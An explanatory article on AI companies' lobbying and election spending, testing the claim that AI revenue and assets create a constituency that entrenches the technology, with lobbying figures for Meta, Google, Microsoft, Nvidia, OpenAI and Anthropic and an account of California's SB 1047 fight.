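# AI industry political spending and lobbying against slowing AI development

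## The entrenchment claim and how money reaches American politics

AI industry political spending is the money that AI companies, their suppliers and their investors put into lobbying and elections. It has grown since 2023, as lawmakers in California, New York, Washington and Brussels worked on rules for the most advanced AI systems. Most of it has gone toward defeating, delaying or overriding such rules, and some toward passing them. The central companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published by Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter limits on election spending, groups them with Nvidia, Palantir and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. Nvidia makes chips, and Palantir builds custom AI platforms for companies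 and government agencies. All of these companies profit when AI grows, but they may not want the same laws.

### How the claim runs

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI suspect that this spending is a sign of entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes hard to restrict because jobs, assets, revenue and services come to depend on it. They argue that AI companies earn revenue and build assets, above all data centers, that pay off only if demand keeps growing. Whoever holds that revenue and those assets would lose from a legal limit on growth, so the holders organize and spend money on politics. In this account, they become a self-protecting constituency, a group that gains from a technology's continued growth and acts politically to defend it. Their political activity makes limits harder to pass, which lets AI grow further. The constituency then has more to spend and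 more to lose, so the next limit is even harder to pass.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a version of the entrenchment claim within a much larger argument that economies and states serve ordinary people largely because they need people's labor and taxes, and that AI could gradually remove that need without a sudden takeover. The paper expects political spending to contribute, as firms that replace workers with AI use their "growing economic power to shape both policy and public opinion" and the resulting policies make those firms richer still. It adds that AI companies already have a profit motive to resist some regulation, and that this motive should strengthen as the value of their systems becomes clear. It offers little historical evidence beyond a sentence on the tobacco industry's decades of lobbying and advertising. Tobacco is an awkward precedent, since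 cigarette makers held off controls for decades but eventually faced heavy taxes, warning labels and advertising bans.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks the narrower question of whether governments could still restrain AI development if they one day wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organization that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Much of the paper concerns chips and algorithms, but two of its fifteen obstacles amount to the entrenchment claim. One is society's dependence on AI, including investments that assume continued progress. The other is the influence of AI companies, whose leaders Barnett expects to see enormous personal rewards in continuing. The paper's table marks each of these as aggravating the other, which is the same loop described earlier. It rates dependence as difficult to reverse but company influence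 as reversible. These ratings suggest that lobbying alone entrenches AI less than jobs and services that cannot do without it.

If the loop is real, delaying a pause makes it harder to achieve. Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* against waiting until AI can do most jobs as well as skilled humans. By then, Dickens argues, AI will be so valuable that the temptation to continue will be intense and industry lobbyists will resist any pause. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, simulates the loop. In the simulation, lobbying grows exponentially with the AI labs' share of power and weakens laws after they pass, through enforcement gaps, carve-outs and revolving-door appointments. The post calibrates its curve to recent growth in lobbying, which is a short record for projecting exponential growth.

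Each step can fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, the revenue that feeds the loop may stall too. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, doubts that economic forces are as strong as people think, and lists valuable technologies that societies held back over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Much of that list has little bearing on entrenchment, because human cloning and geoengineering never had a large industry to defend them. Nuclear power did have one, but Leicht notes in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that its growth in the United States stalled after the Three Mile Island accident, even though the government had strong civilian and military reasons to want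 it.

Leicht also describes the same mechanism working against new technology. The American longshoremen's union defeated a push for port automation, and Leicht expects "AI longshoremen" to emerge among white-collar workers, who are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers. Dickens similarly concedes that the public already dislikes AI, and that job losses might create enough political will for a pause to outweigh the money against it. The entrenchment claim therefore holds only if the people who gain from AI acquire political influence faster than the people who lose from it.

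### The theory beneath it

The oldest part of the argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* explains why many groups with a common interest never act on it. Suppose a law would make everyone slightly safer. Each citizen would benefit whether or not they campaigned for it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Unless the group is small, or something compels or rewards its members, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests", Olson wrote, in a line quoted by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. But when a handful of companies face a costly law, each may stand to lose enough to hire a lobbyist on its own, so concentrated interests tend to beat dispersed ones. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, in a paper on this supposed paradox of group size, replies that very large constituencies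 such as women and Black Americans have produced much bigger movements than small ones, because a large group has more resources and more potential contributors. Salience, the attention voters pay to an issue when deciding how to vote, can also make up for a lack of organization.

According to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) adopted Olson's point about compact groups and treated regulation as something such groups buy. An industry that can use the government's power to compel people can get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices, and in return it gives political parties votes and resources. Stigler's example is the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads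 carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete well. Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks that served one railroad station twice the payload of trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Industry influence of this kind is usually called regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry shapes rules for its own benefit, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in a chapter on the article, note that Stigler never used the phrase there. His most famous line is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Another anniversary essay in ProMarket, mostly admiring, gives that line as its main example of Stigler overclaiming.

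The part about time comes from *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), in which the political scientist Paul Pierson studied how government programs change the politics around them. Some programs create "spoils" that give people a reason to organize. After Congress made Civil War pensions more generous, for example, veterans organized to demand better ones. Other programs lead people into commitments they cannot easily undo. Social Security pays today's pensions out of today's contributions, so a switch to private accounts would have made one generation of workers pay twice, and Ronald Reagan could not attempt it. Britain had no mature scheme of that kind, and Margaret Thatcher moved much of its pension provision into private hands. Pierson took this idea of lock-in from economists who study technology, who found it where fixed costs are high, products improve with use, people gain by using what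 others use, and expectations of success are self-fulfilling. AI plausibly meets all four conditions, and data centers are the obvious fixed cost. But Pierson studied people to whom the state had promised benefits, and a company that builds a data center has no such promise, so applying his argument to a private technology needs separate evidence.

### What the claim predicts, and what else might explain the spending

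If the entrenchment claim is right, opposition to limits on AI should grow as AI revenue and assets grow. It should also spread from developers to their suppliers, their investors and eventually their users, and succeed more often over time.

Rising spending is weak evidence for the prediction about growth, because companies lobby when bills threaten them and legislatures have been writing more AI bills. Spending that kept rising with revenue through a year with few such bills would be better evidence. For the prediction about spread, the most useful evidence would come from organizations that use AI. Chip makers and investors profit from the developers' growth, so they have much the same reasons to oppose a slowdown. If a hospital or bank joined them because it could no longer operate without AI, that would show dependence on AI leading to political opposition.

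Success is the hardest to judge. Stigler expected larger industries to face higher costs in obtaining legislation, because the programs they want cost society more and arouse more opposition. He thought these costs would probably rise more slowly than industry size, but size alone still does not guarantee success. Pierson argues that lock-in often shows as an absence of conflict, because the alternative becomes so implausible that nobody proposes it. An industry that wins many public political fights may therefore be less entrenched than one that faces no challenge.

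Other explanations fit much of the same behavior, the simplest being that businesses dislike regulation. Pierson cites David Vogel's work on the early 1970s, when new federal rules affecting many industries prompted executives to form or revive groups such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. Those firms did not need profits from a new technology to start opposing regulation. If AI companies are also reacting to regulation, their spending should rise and fall with the bills under consideration, whatever happens to revenue.

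Ideology is a second possible explanation. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have set off a cycle of wonder, fear and hasty legislation, and that the general law of fraud, injury and contract can handle most of what AI brings. A person with no AI shares can believe that. Donors who acted on this belief would oppose AI laws even if the laws cost them nothing, and would have opposed them when AI earned little. In practice, belief and financial interest are hard to separate because the people who hold this belief often own part of an AI company. Barnett observes that AI companies select leaders who believe in the upside of advanced AI.

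Firms may also use politics against each other. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a blog post, reports the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's argument. Rules that really do protect health or safety can still favor large companies, which absorb the cost of compliance more easily. Drug approval works this way, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove out many smaller banks. Dickinson makes the same complaint about laws written for a single technology, which he expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a legal threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. If competition drives the spending, the industry should split, with some developers backing rules that their rivals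 would find expensive, whereas if entrenchment drives it, developers should be more united.

### Safety rules and slowdowns

Most of the laws in dispute since 2023 are safety rules. They require companies to test, disclose, report or answer for harm, but leave them free to train their next model. A slowdown is a deliberate limit on how fast more capable AI is developed, from a mandatory waiting period to a full pause. Grace also counts any demand for proof of safety before a particular development goes ahead, since that implies slower progress.

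Barnett's plan for a strict slowdown would have governments ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, restrict research that undermines the limit, and verify one another's compliance. Existing models would keep running. This would considerably reduce the entrenchment problem, because users would keep the services they rely on and developers could keep selling them. Those who had paid in advance for growth, such as investors in data centers planned for better models, would lose the most.

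A fight over a safety rule is thus only indirect evidence of how the industry would respond to a slowdown. It may understate the resistance, because a pause threatens far more money than a reporting requirement does. It may also overstate the resistance, because a company could oppose a clumsy disclosure law in one state and still accept a pause that bound all its competitors. But the two are firmly connected in one respect. As Barnett points out, steering or slowing AI takes largely the same monitoring as halting it, so an industry that defeats monitoring today also makes a later slowdown harder.

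### Preemption and the channels of influence

In the United States, much of the dispute is over which level of government may legislate on AI. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all. This is called preemption. Congress can replace the state rules with a federal standard or preempt them without setting one. A moratorium on state AI laws, meaning a temporary ban on enforcing them, sets no federal standard in their place while it lasts. (In local politics, a moratorium usually means a temporary ban on building data centers, which is a separate dispute.) Preemption lets a company deal with one legislature instead of fifty, which saves on compliance and lobbying.

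Lobbying is paid contact with officials to influence policy. Federal law requires companies to report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which bills or issues their lobbyists worked on, but not which side they took. A filing can therefore show that a developer lobbied on an AI bill, but finding out whether it wanted the bill defeated, amended or passed requires letters, testimony or news reporting.

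Companies also lobby through trade associations, which collect dues from many firms and represent them jointly. A member can let the association attack a bill that it would rather not oppose under its own name. Associations also offer one answer to Olson's question of who pays for a common cause. Stigler mentions a theory, which he describes as untested, that they finance lobbying by selling useful services to their members.

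Election spending aims to influence who becomes a lawmaker. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* opened the way for such committees. Stigler wrote four decades earlier that legislators who refuse favors to large industries can expect those industries to "dedicate themselves to the election of a more complaisant successor". According to Campaign Legal Center, AI donors are following the model of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections and lobbying to fend off strict oversight. Researchers disagree about how much such money changes policy. Part of any effect would be invisible, since a legislator who fears a well-funded opponent may drop a bill before anyone spends money.

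Super PACs must name their donors, but nonprofits known as dark money groups can spend on politics without doing so. These groups can run their own advertisements or give to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit but not its donors. Totals compiled from public filings therefore miss some of the industry's political spending, and outsiders cannot tell how much.

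## Federal lobbying by AI companies and where the money comes from

OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023, a year after it released ChatGPT, and spent $260,000 on lobbying that year, according to Axios (2025). In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $1.2 million and Anthropic spent nearly $2 million. Both still spend far less than Meta, which spent $26.3 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI.

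Federal lobbying by six of the main companies, in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.2 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14.5 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 | – |
| Microsoft | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | – |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | part of 7.5 |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | part of 7.5 |
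| Anthropic | 0.2–0.3 | 0.7 | about 3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | part of 7.5 |

Most of these figures come from Issue One, an advocacy group that wants less money in politics and stricter rules for social media. Its *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* covers 2025, and its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026. Minkin's *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration*, also from Issue One, gives totals for 2024 and the percentage changes used to calculate most of the 2023 figures. The first-quarter figures for 2026 come from Fortune (2026) and the campaign group Tech Oversight, and Meta's latest from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

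Anthropic's early figures are the least certain. It registered its own lobbyists only in March 2024 and paid outside firms before that. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts its first-year spending at $210,000, while PowerMap (2026), a website about corporate influence, lists $280,000 for 2023 and $720,000 for 2024. *AI Giants Anthropic and Open AI Supercharged Lobbying Spending Under Trump* (2026), by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, found that Anthropic spent 494% more in the five quarters from January 2025 than in the five before. That implies about $0.8 million between October 2023 and December 2024, which is roughly consistent with PowerMap's 2024 figure.

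Lobbying totals also vary by source. Issue One puts Alphabet's spending at $5.3 million in the second quarter of 2026, but Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) puts Google's at $3.57 million, probably because the two counts treat subsidiaries and outside firms differently. The newest figure for the AI companies has the same problem. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. POGO puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026. Its growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own reports for that quarter add up to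 only $4.4 million. POGO's count must be broader, so its trend is safer to use than a comparison between its totals and the companies' reports.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia accounted for about 2% of the six companies' lobbying spending in 2023, 17% in 2025 and 24% in the second quarter of 2026. The entrenchment claim predicts such a rise, but some of the companies fit it poorly. Microsoft has invested heavily in AI, yet its lobbying spending fell slightly in both 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's stayed at about $0.6 million in both 2023 and 2024, while sales of its AI chips rose sharply. It then rose nearly eightfold in 2025, when the government was deciding which chips Nvidia could sell to China. Pending government decisions explain that timing better than revenue does. They may also explain some of the increase in 2026, since POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about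 half of them aimed at reducing harms.

### What the companies lobbied on, and what the filings leave out

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), its filing for the second quarter, lists more than a dozen bills. Several concern export controls on chips, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. Others deal with children's online safety, military AI and the reporting of job losses. The filing also lists energy infrastructure, which data centers need, and military procurement, including the "acceptable use policy" at the center of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Another heading, AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", is very broad.

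The other companies lobbied on some of the same subjects. Nvidia lobbied on chip trade, export control reform and energy in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). OpenAI's subjects in early 2026 included cloud infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy, according to a profile of its chief executive, Sam Altman, by the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinizes corporate influence on government. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) calls federal preemption of state AI rules a dominant topic of AI lobbying in 2025.

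Lobbying filings don't state a company's position, so companies on opposite sides can list the same bill. Axios (2025) reported that in the second quarter of 2025, Anthropic lobbied on the AI provisions of a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed that moratorium. Anthropic has also argued for tighter export controls on chip sales to China, while Nvidia wants to make those sales. A combined total like POGO's therefore includes money that companies spent on opposing sides.

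A filing also gives one total for the quarter, not broken down by subject. The millions Meta reports cover lobbying on social media as well as AI. For example, Issue One says Meta tried to insert legal immunity for its industry into a child safety bill. The share spent on AI policy is unknown, and for Meta, Google and Microsoft it could be well under half.

Trade associations file their own lobbying reports. TechNet reported spending $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and NetChoice $60,000, according to Issue One. *The United States*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI among TechNet's members. An association's filing does not break down its lobbying by member, so outsiders cannot tell how much of TechNet's lobbying OpenAI paid for or what OpenAI asked it to do. Federal reports also omit public advertising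 campaigns and lobbying in state capitals, where many of the AI bills are.

The filings show whom the companies hire. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its first-quarter report that its new lobbyists included a former White House liaison to the Senate under President Biden and a House member's former deputy chief of staff who had left that job in January 2026. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for the six companies in the second quarter, 31 of them at outside firms that served at least two of the six.

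Many organizations outside the AI industry now lobby on AI. *Generative Influence*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI at least once in 2025, for clients in virtually every sector. The number of lobbyists working on AI had risen by nearly 170% in three years, and the number working on data centers by nearly 500%.

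Public Citizen's numbers include clients on every side, so they cannot show whether organizations that use AI have begun to defend it. Film studios and record labels, for example, lobbied for a bill to make companies liable for unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness.

Estimates of what all these clients pay are also hard to combine. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) gives more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% in a year. That increase implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than Bloomberg Government's record for the fourth, so the two sources must have counted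 differently, though both found strong growth.

### Gifts to the 2025 inauguration

Lobbying reports do not include gifts to a president's inaugural committee, which pays for the ceremonies and parties around the swearing-in. Campaign Legal Center's *The Impact of Big Money and Secret Spending on Trump's Second Inauguration* explains that these committees may accept corporate money and donations of any size. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft each gave $1 million to Donald Trump's committee, according to Minkin. Altman personally gave $1 million, more than half of what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2024. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes the gift as Altman's largest direct political contribution. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, another company Altman cofounded, gave $5 million to the main pro-Trump super PAC. Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* counts a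 combined $48.6 million from 28 technology companies in inaugural gifts and donations for Trump's new White House ballroom.

Donors made these gifts after the election, so the money could not affect who won. They more likely wanted access and goodwill. Campaign Legal Center argues that the money produced clear "returns" in influence over policy, but the timing alone cannot prove this. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so the industry would probably have got some of what it wanted without the gifts. Google, Meta and Amazon also had a reason largely unrelated to AI to court the new president, because the federal government was suing them under antitrust law.

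### Lobbying beside revenue

The revenue that funds the AI industry's political spending has grown much faster than its lobbying. Campaign Legal Center puts total US AI market revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and says that by some measures it has already passed $100 billion in 2026. Anthropic allows a closer comparison because it sells little besides AI. In November 2026, Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The growth rates in that report imply roughly $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion for the second.

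| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Its federal lobbying | Lobbying per $1,000 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | $1.0 million | 71 cents |
| Q1 2026 | about $4.7 billion | $1.56 million | 33 cents |
| Q2 2026 | about $11.6 billion | $1.97 million | 17 cents |
| Q3 2026 | $17 billion | at most $7.5 million | at most 44 cents |

In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.0 million on lobbying and had $1.4 billion in revenue, a ratio of 71 cents per $1,000. The last row is an upper limit because it attributes to Anthropic all of the $7.5 million that POGO counted for three companies. If Anthropic spent about as much as in the previous quarter, the ratio was close to 12 cents per $1,000. Even the upper limit is well below the ratio a year earlier. For its lobbying to grow as fast as its revenue, Anthropic would have needed to spend about $12 million in the quarter,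 twice as much as Meta.

The entrenchment claim could still be true despite the falling ratio, because a company's influence depends on how much it spends compared with its opponents, and Anthropic's spending roughly doubled in a year. A Washington office is also partly a fixed cost, so it takes up a smaller share of revenue as a company grows. But the ratio does suggest that revenue is a poor guide to how much these companies will spend. Anthropic spends 12 cents on lobbying per $1,000 of revenue and could easily afford ten times as much, so its spending is probably limited by how much useful lobbying there is to do. Election spending, which lobbying figures exclude, has no such limit.

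### Whose money it is

Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft supplied more than four fifths of the six companies' lobbying money in 2025. They earn most of their income from older businesses such as advertising and office software, so it is misleading to call much of this money "AI revenue". Meta has employed federal lobbyists since 2009. The AI industry therefore gets a large part of its political protection from companies that already knew how to influence Congress. Their lobbying would survive a collapse in AI revenue, although they might then direct it at other issues.

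Nvidia comes closest to fitting the simple version of the claim, because it makes large profits from selling AI chips and lobbies to sell more of them. Frontier developers are harder to classify. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Fortune's account of the filing. Its revenue could easily cover its lobbying, but in a quarter when it spends more than it earns, it has to make up the difference with investors' money or cash reserves.

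Venture capital firms pay for lobbying with the fees their investors pay and the gains on companies they backed earlier. Andreessen Horowitz spent $950,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.7 million in 2024, Axios reported, and $1.3 million in the third quarter of 2025 alone. Its lobbying that quarter included cryptocurrency and financial technology as well as AI. The firm may be using money it made from one technology to defend another.

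The largest political donations from individuals are far bigger than the companies' lobbying budgets. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife donated $25 million, more than eight times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025. Founders' wealth is largely in shares, which investors price on expected future profits. Campaign Legal Center reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at close to $1 trillion. Their combined value is nearly fifty times the American AI market's total revenue in 2025. Sam Altman's wealth is a partial exception to this reliance on shares. The Revolving Door Project cites a Forbes estimate that Altman is worth $3.4 billion, which would be about a third of one percent of OpenAI even if it were all OpenAI stock.

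This dependence on expected profits changes the entrenchment argument. Political spending can start long before a technology earns much, because shareholders already have something to defend. They would lose even from a slowdown that left current sales alone, such as Barnett's plan, because their shares would probably fall sharply. Companies have also made commitments based on these expectations. Anthropic disclosed in its filing about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, equal to thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Expectations can fall much faster than revenue, which would reduce the wealth available for political spending.

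People with this kind of wealth do not all take the same side. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that Amodei had given the money to a group that supports AI safeguards. Three months later, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Amodei's gift is a counterexample, though it is small compared with the Brockmans' $25 million.

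## California's SB 1047 and the law that followed it

The first big fight over a frontier AI law took place in Sacramento, so federal lobbying reports do not cover it. In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent the largest AI models from causing catastrophes. The legislature passed it in August by wide margins, over the objections of most of the AI industry, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. On September 29, 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill by Wiener.

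### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also applied to large-scale fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that cost more than $10 million. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to two of the bill's loudest critics, that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

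Before training such a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut it down. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

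The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

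The bill would have barred companies from silencing or punishing employees who warned the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI and accused it of recklessness, supported the bill partly for this reason. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, Kokotajlo believed the bill would have prevented or exposed a 2022 incident in which Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an OpenAI model without approval. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about the bill but said little about its whistleblower protections.

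SB 1047 would have let developers train models of any size without a license or permission, so it was not a pause. It would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have kept a particular product off the market. But the developer would have judged that risk itself and answered for its judgment later. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), a law professor, a computer scientist and two pioneers of modern AI called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

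### Who opposed it and who supported it

More than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill, over three times as many as supported it, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation", and Google wrote that it would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, circulated a letter that more than 130 founders signed. After the bill passed, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto it. The coalition objected to liability "regardless of culpability" and to a rule that cloud providers identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model.

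OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in an August 21 letter that it supported the bill's focus on safety but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. It argued that national security agencies should handle weapons risks and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. The letter endorsed three bills in Congress. By OpenAI's description, one backed a federal AI safety institute, and the others widened access to research resources and funded AI education. None of these measures would have put duties on developers comparable to those in SB 1047.

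The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the most public campaign against the bill. It attacked the bill on its podcast and asked listeners to act against it. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of the campaign, reports that the firm also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in a letter that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Martin Casado, one of its partners, later told Fortune (2024), "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?"

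Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, also urged Newsom to veto the bill. They called their intervention in state politics "somewhat unusual," Government Technology reported. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed the bill separately. Many of these opponents relied on each other, so the long list of opponents overstates how many reached their view independently. Pelosi cited both the House members and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and Lofgren.

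If the entrenchment claim is right, opposition will spread from developers to the organizations that use AI. There is little sign of this in the case of SB 1047, but the opposition to another California bill from the same session, on discrimination by AI systems, looks closer to it. Nearly 100 companies across many industries opposed that bill, including the insurer Blue Shield of California and the drug maker Pfizer, according to KQED. But the bill would have regulated companies that used AI to make decisions about people, so their opposition may show only that companies dislike rules that apply to them, whether or not they depend on AI.

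AI developers were divided over the bill. Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, called it a "tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill. Anthropic at first offered support only if lawmakers amended the bill. It objected to "broad pre-harm enforcement" and wanted to remove a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Lawmakers dropped the division but kept a nine-member board, limited when the state could seek penalties, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this". Some supporters counted this as an endorsement, but *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that Anthropic had declined to take an explicit position.

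This split weakens another charge against the bill, that it was an attempt at regulatory capture by the biggest AI companies. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. They would have had little reason to oppose a bill they expected to protect them from competitors.

### How the objections compare with the text

Y Combinator's letter wrongly warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The version of the bill then before lawmakers required developers to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury, which means knowingly lying under oath. Andreessen Horowitz made the stronger objection that executives would have to swear to vague judgments, such as how likely a safety protocol was to fail, and might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote danger. That could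 have made them cautious, although a prosecutor would still have had to prove a willful falsehood. The final bill required only a signed statement and relied on civil penalties.

Wiener responded to concerns about startups by pointing to the bill's $100 million threshold for the cost of training a model. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several startups in its portfolio had each raised more than that to train models. But a startup can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model. The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way." The final text imposed duties only on developers that trained a covered model or spent over $10 million fine-tuning one, so a startup making a small change would have had no duties.

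The firm also compared the bill to 1990s export controls on computers, which set speed limits that a modern smartphone would exceed. That is a good argument against a threshold based only on computing operations, which get cheaper every year. But the bill's $100 million minimum, which would rise with inflation, largely solves that problem. As computing power got cheaper, a startup could pass 10^26 operations and still spend too little for the bill to apply. Startups would still have been harmed indirectly if a court had shut down a model they relied on or if developers had stopped releasing models for free.

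The most serious argument against the bill concerned open-source models, which developers such as Meta publish for anyone to download and modify. Li wrote that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the people who build on these models. The text does not support this, because it required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, which excludes copies on other people's computers. But the bill also required developers to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models would not cause a catastrophe. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer cannot take it back. For a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, reasonable care might have meant not publishing it. Supporters of the bill could defend that result, but they would have to concede that the bill could affect open source.

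Critics also predicted that AI companies would leave the state. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters to Texas. He added that people had predicted a similar exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law, and it had not happened. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill never mentioned doing business in California. The final definition of a developer did not mention it either, which left room for a lawsuit over whether the state could regulate training elsewhere. But a company that moved and kept selling to Californians would have taken a large risk by counting on winning that case.

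### Critics without much to gain

Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, opposed the bill because of its effect on open source. In Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, said that a developer could test its model properly and still be liable after someone else modified it. Mozilla had some stake in the outcome because it builds on open-source software, but Surman favored AI regulation in general. His concern is consistent with the bill's text, although a developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a defense.

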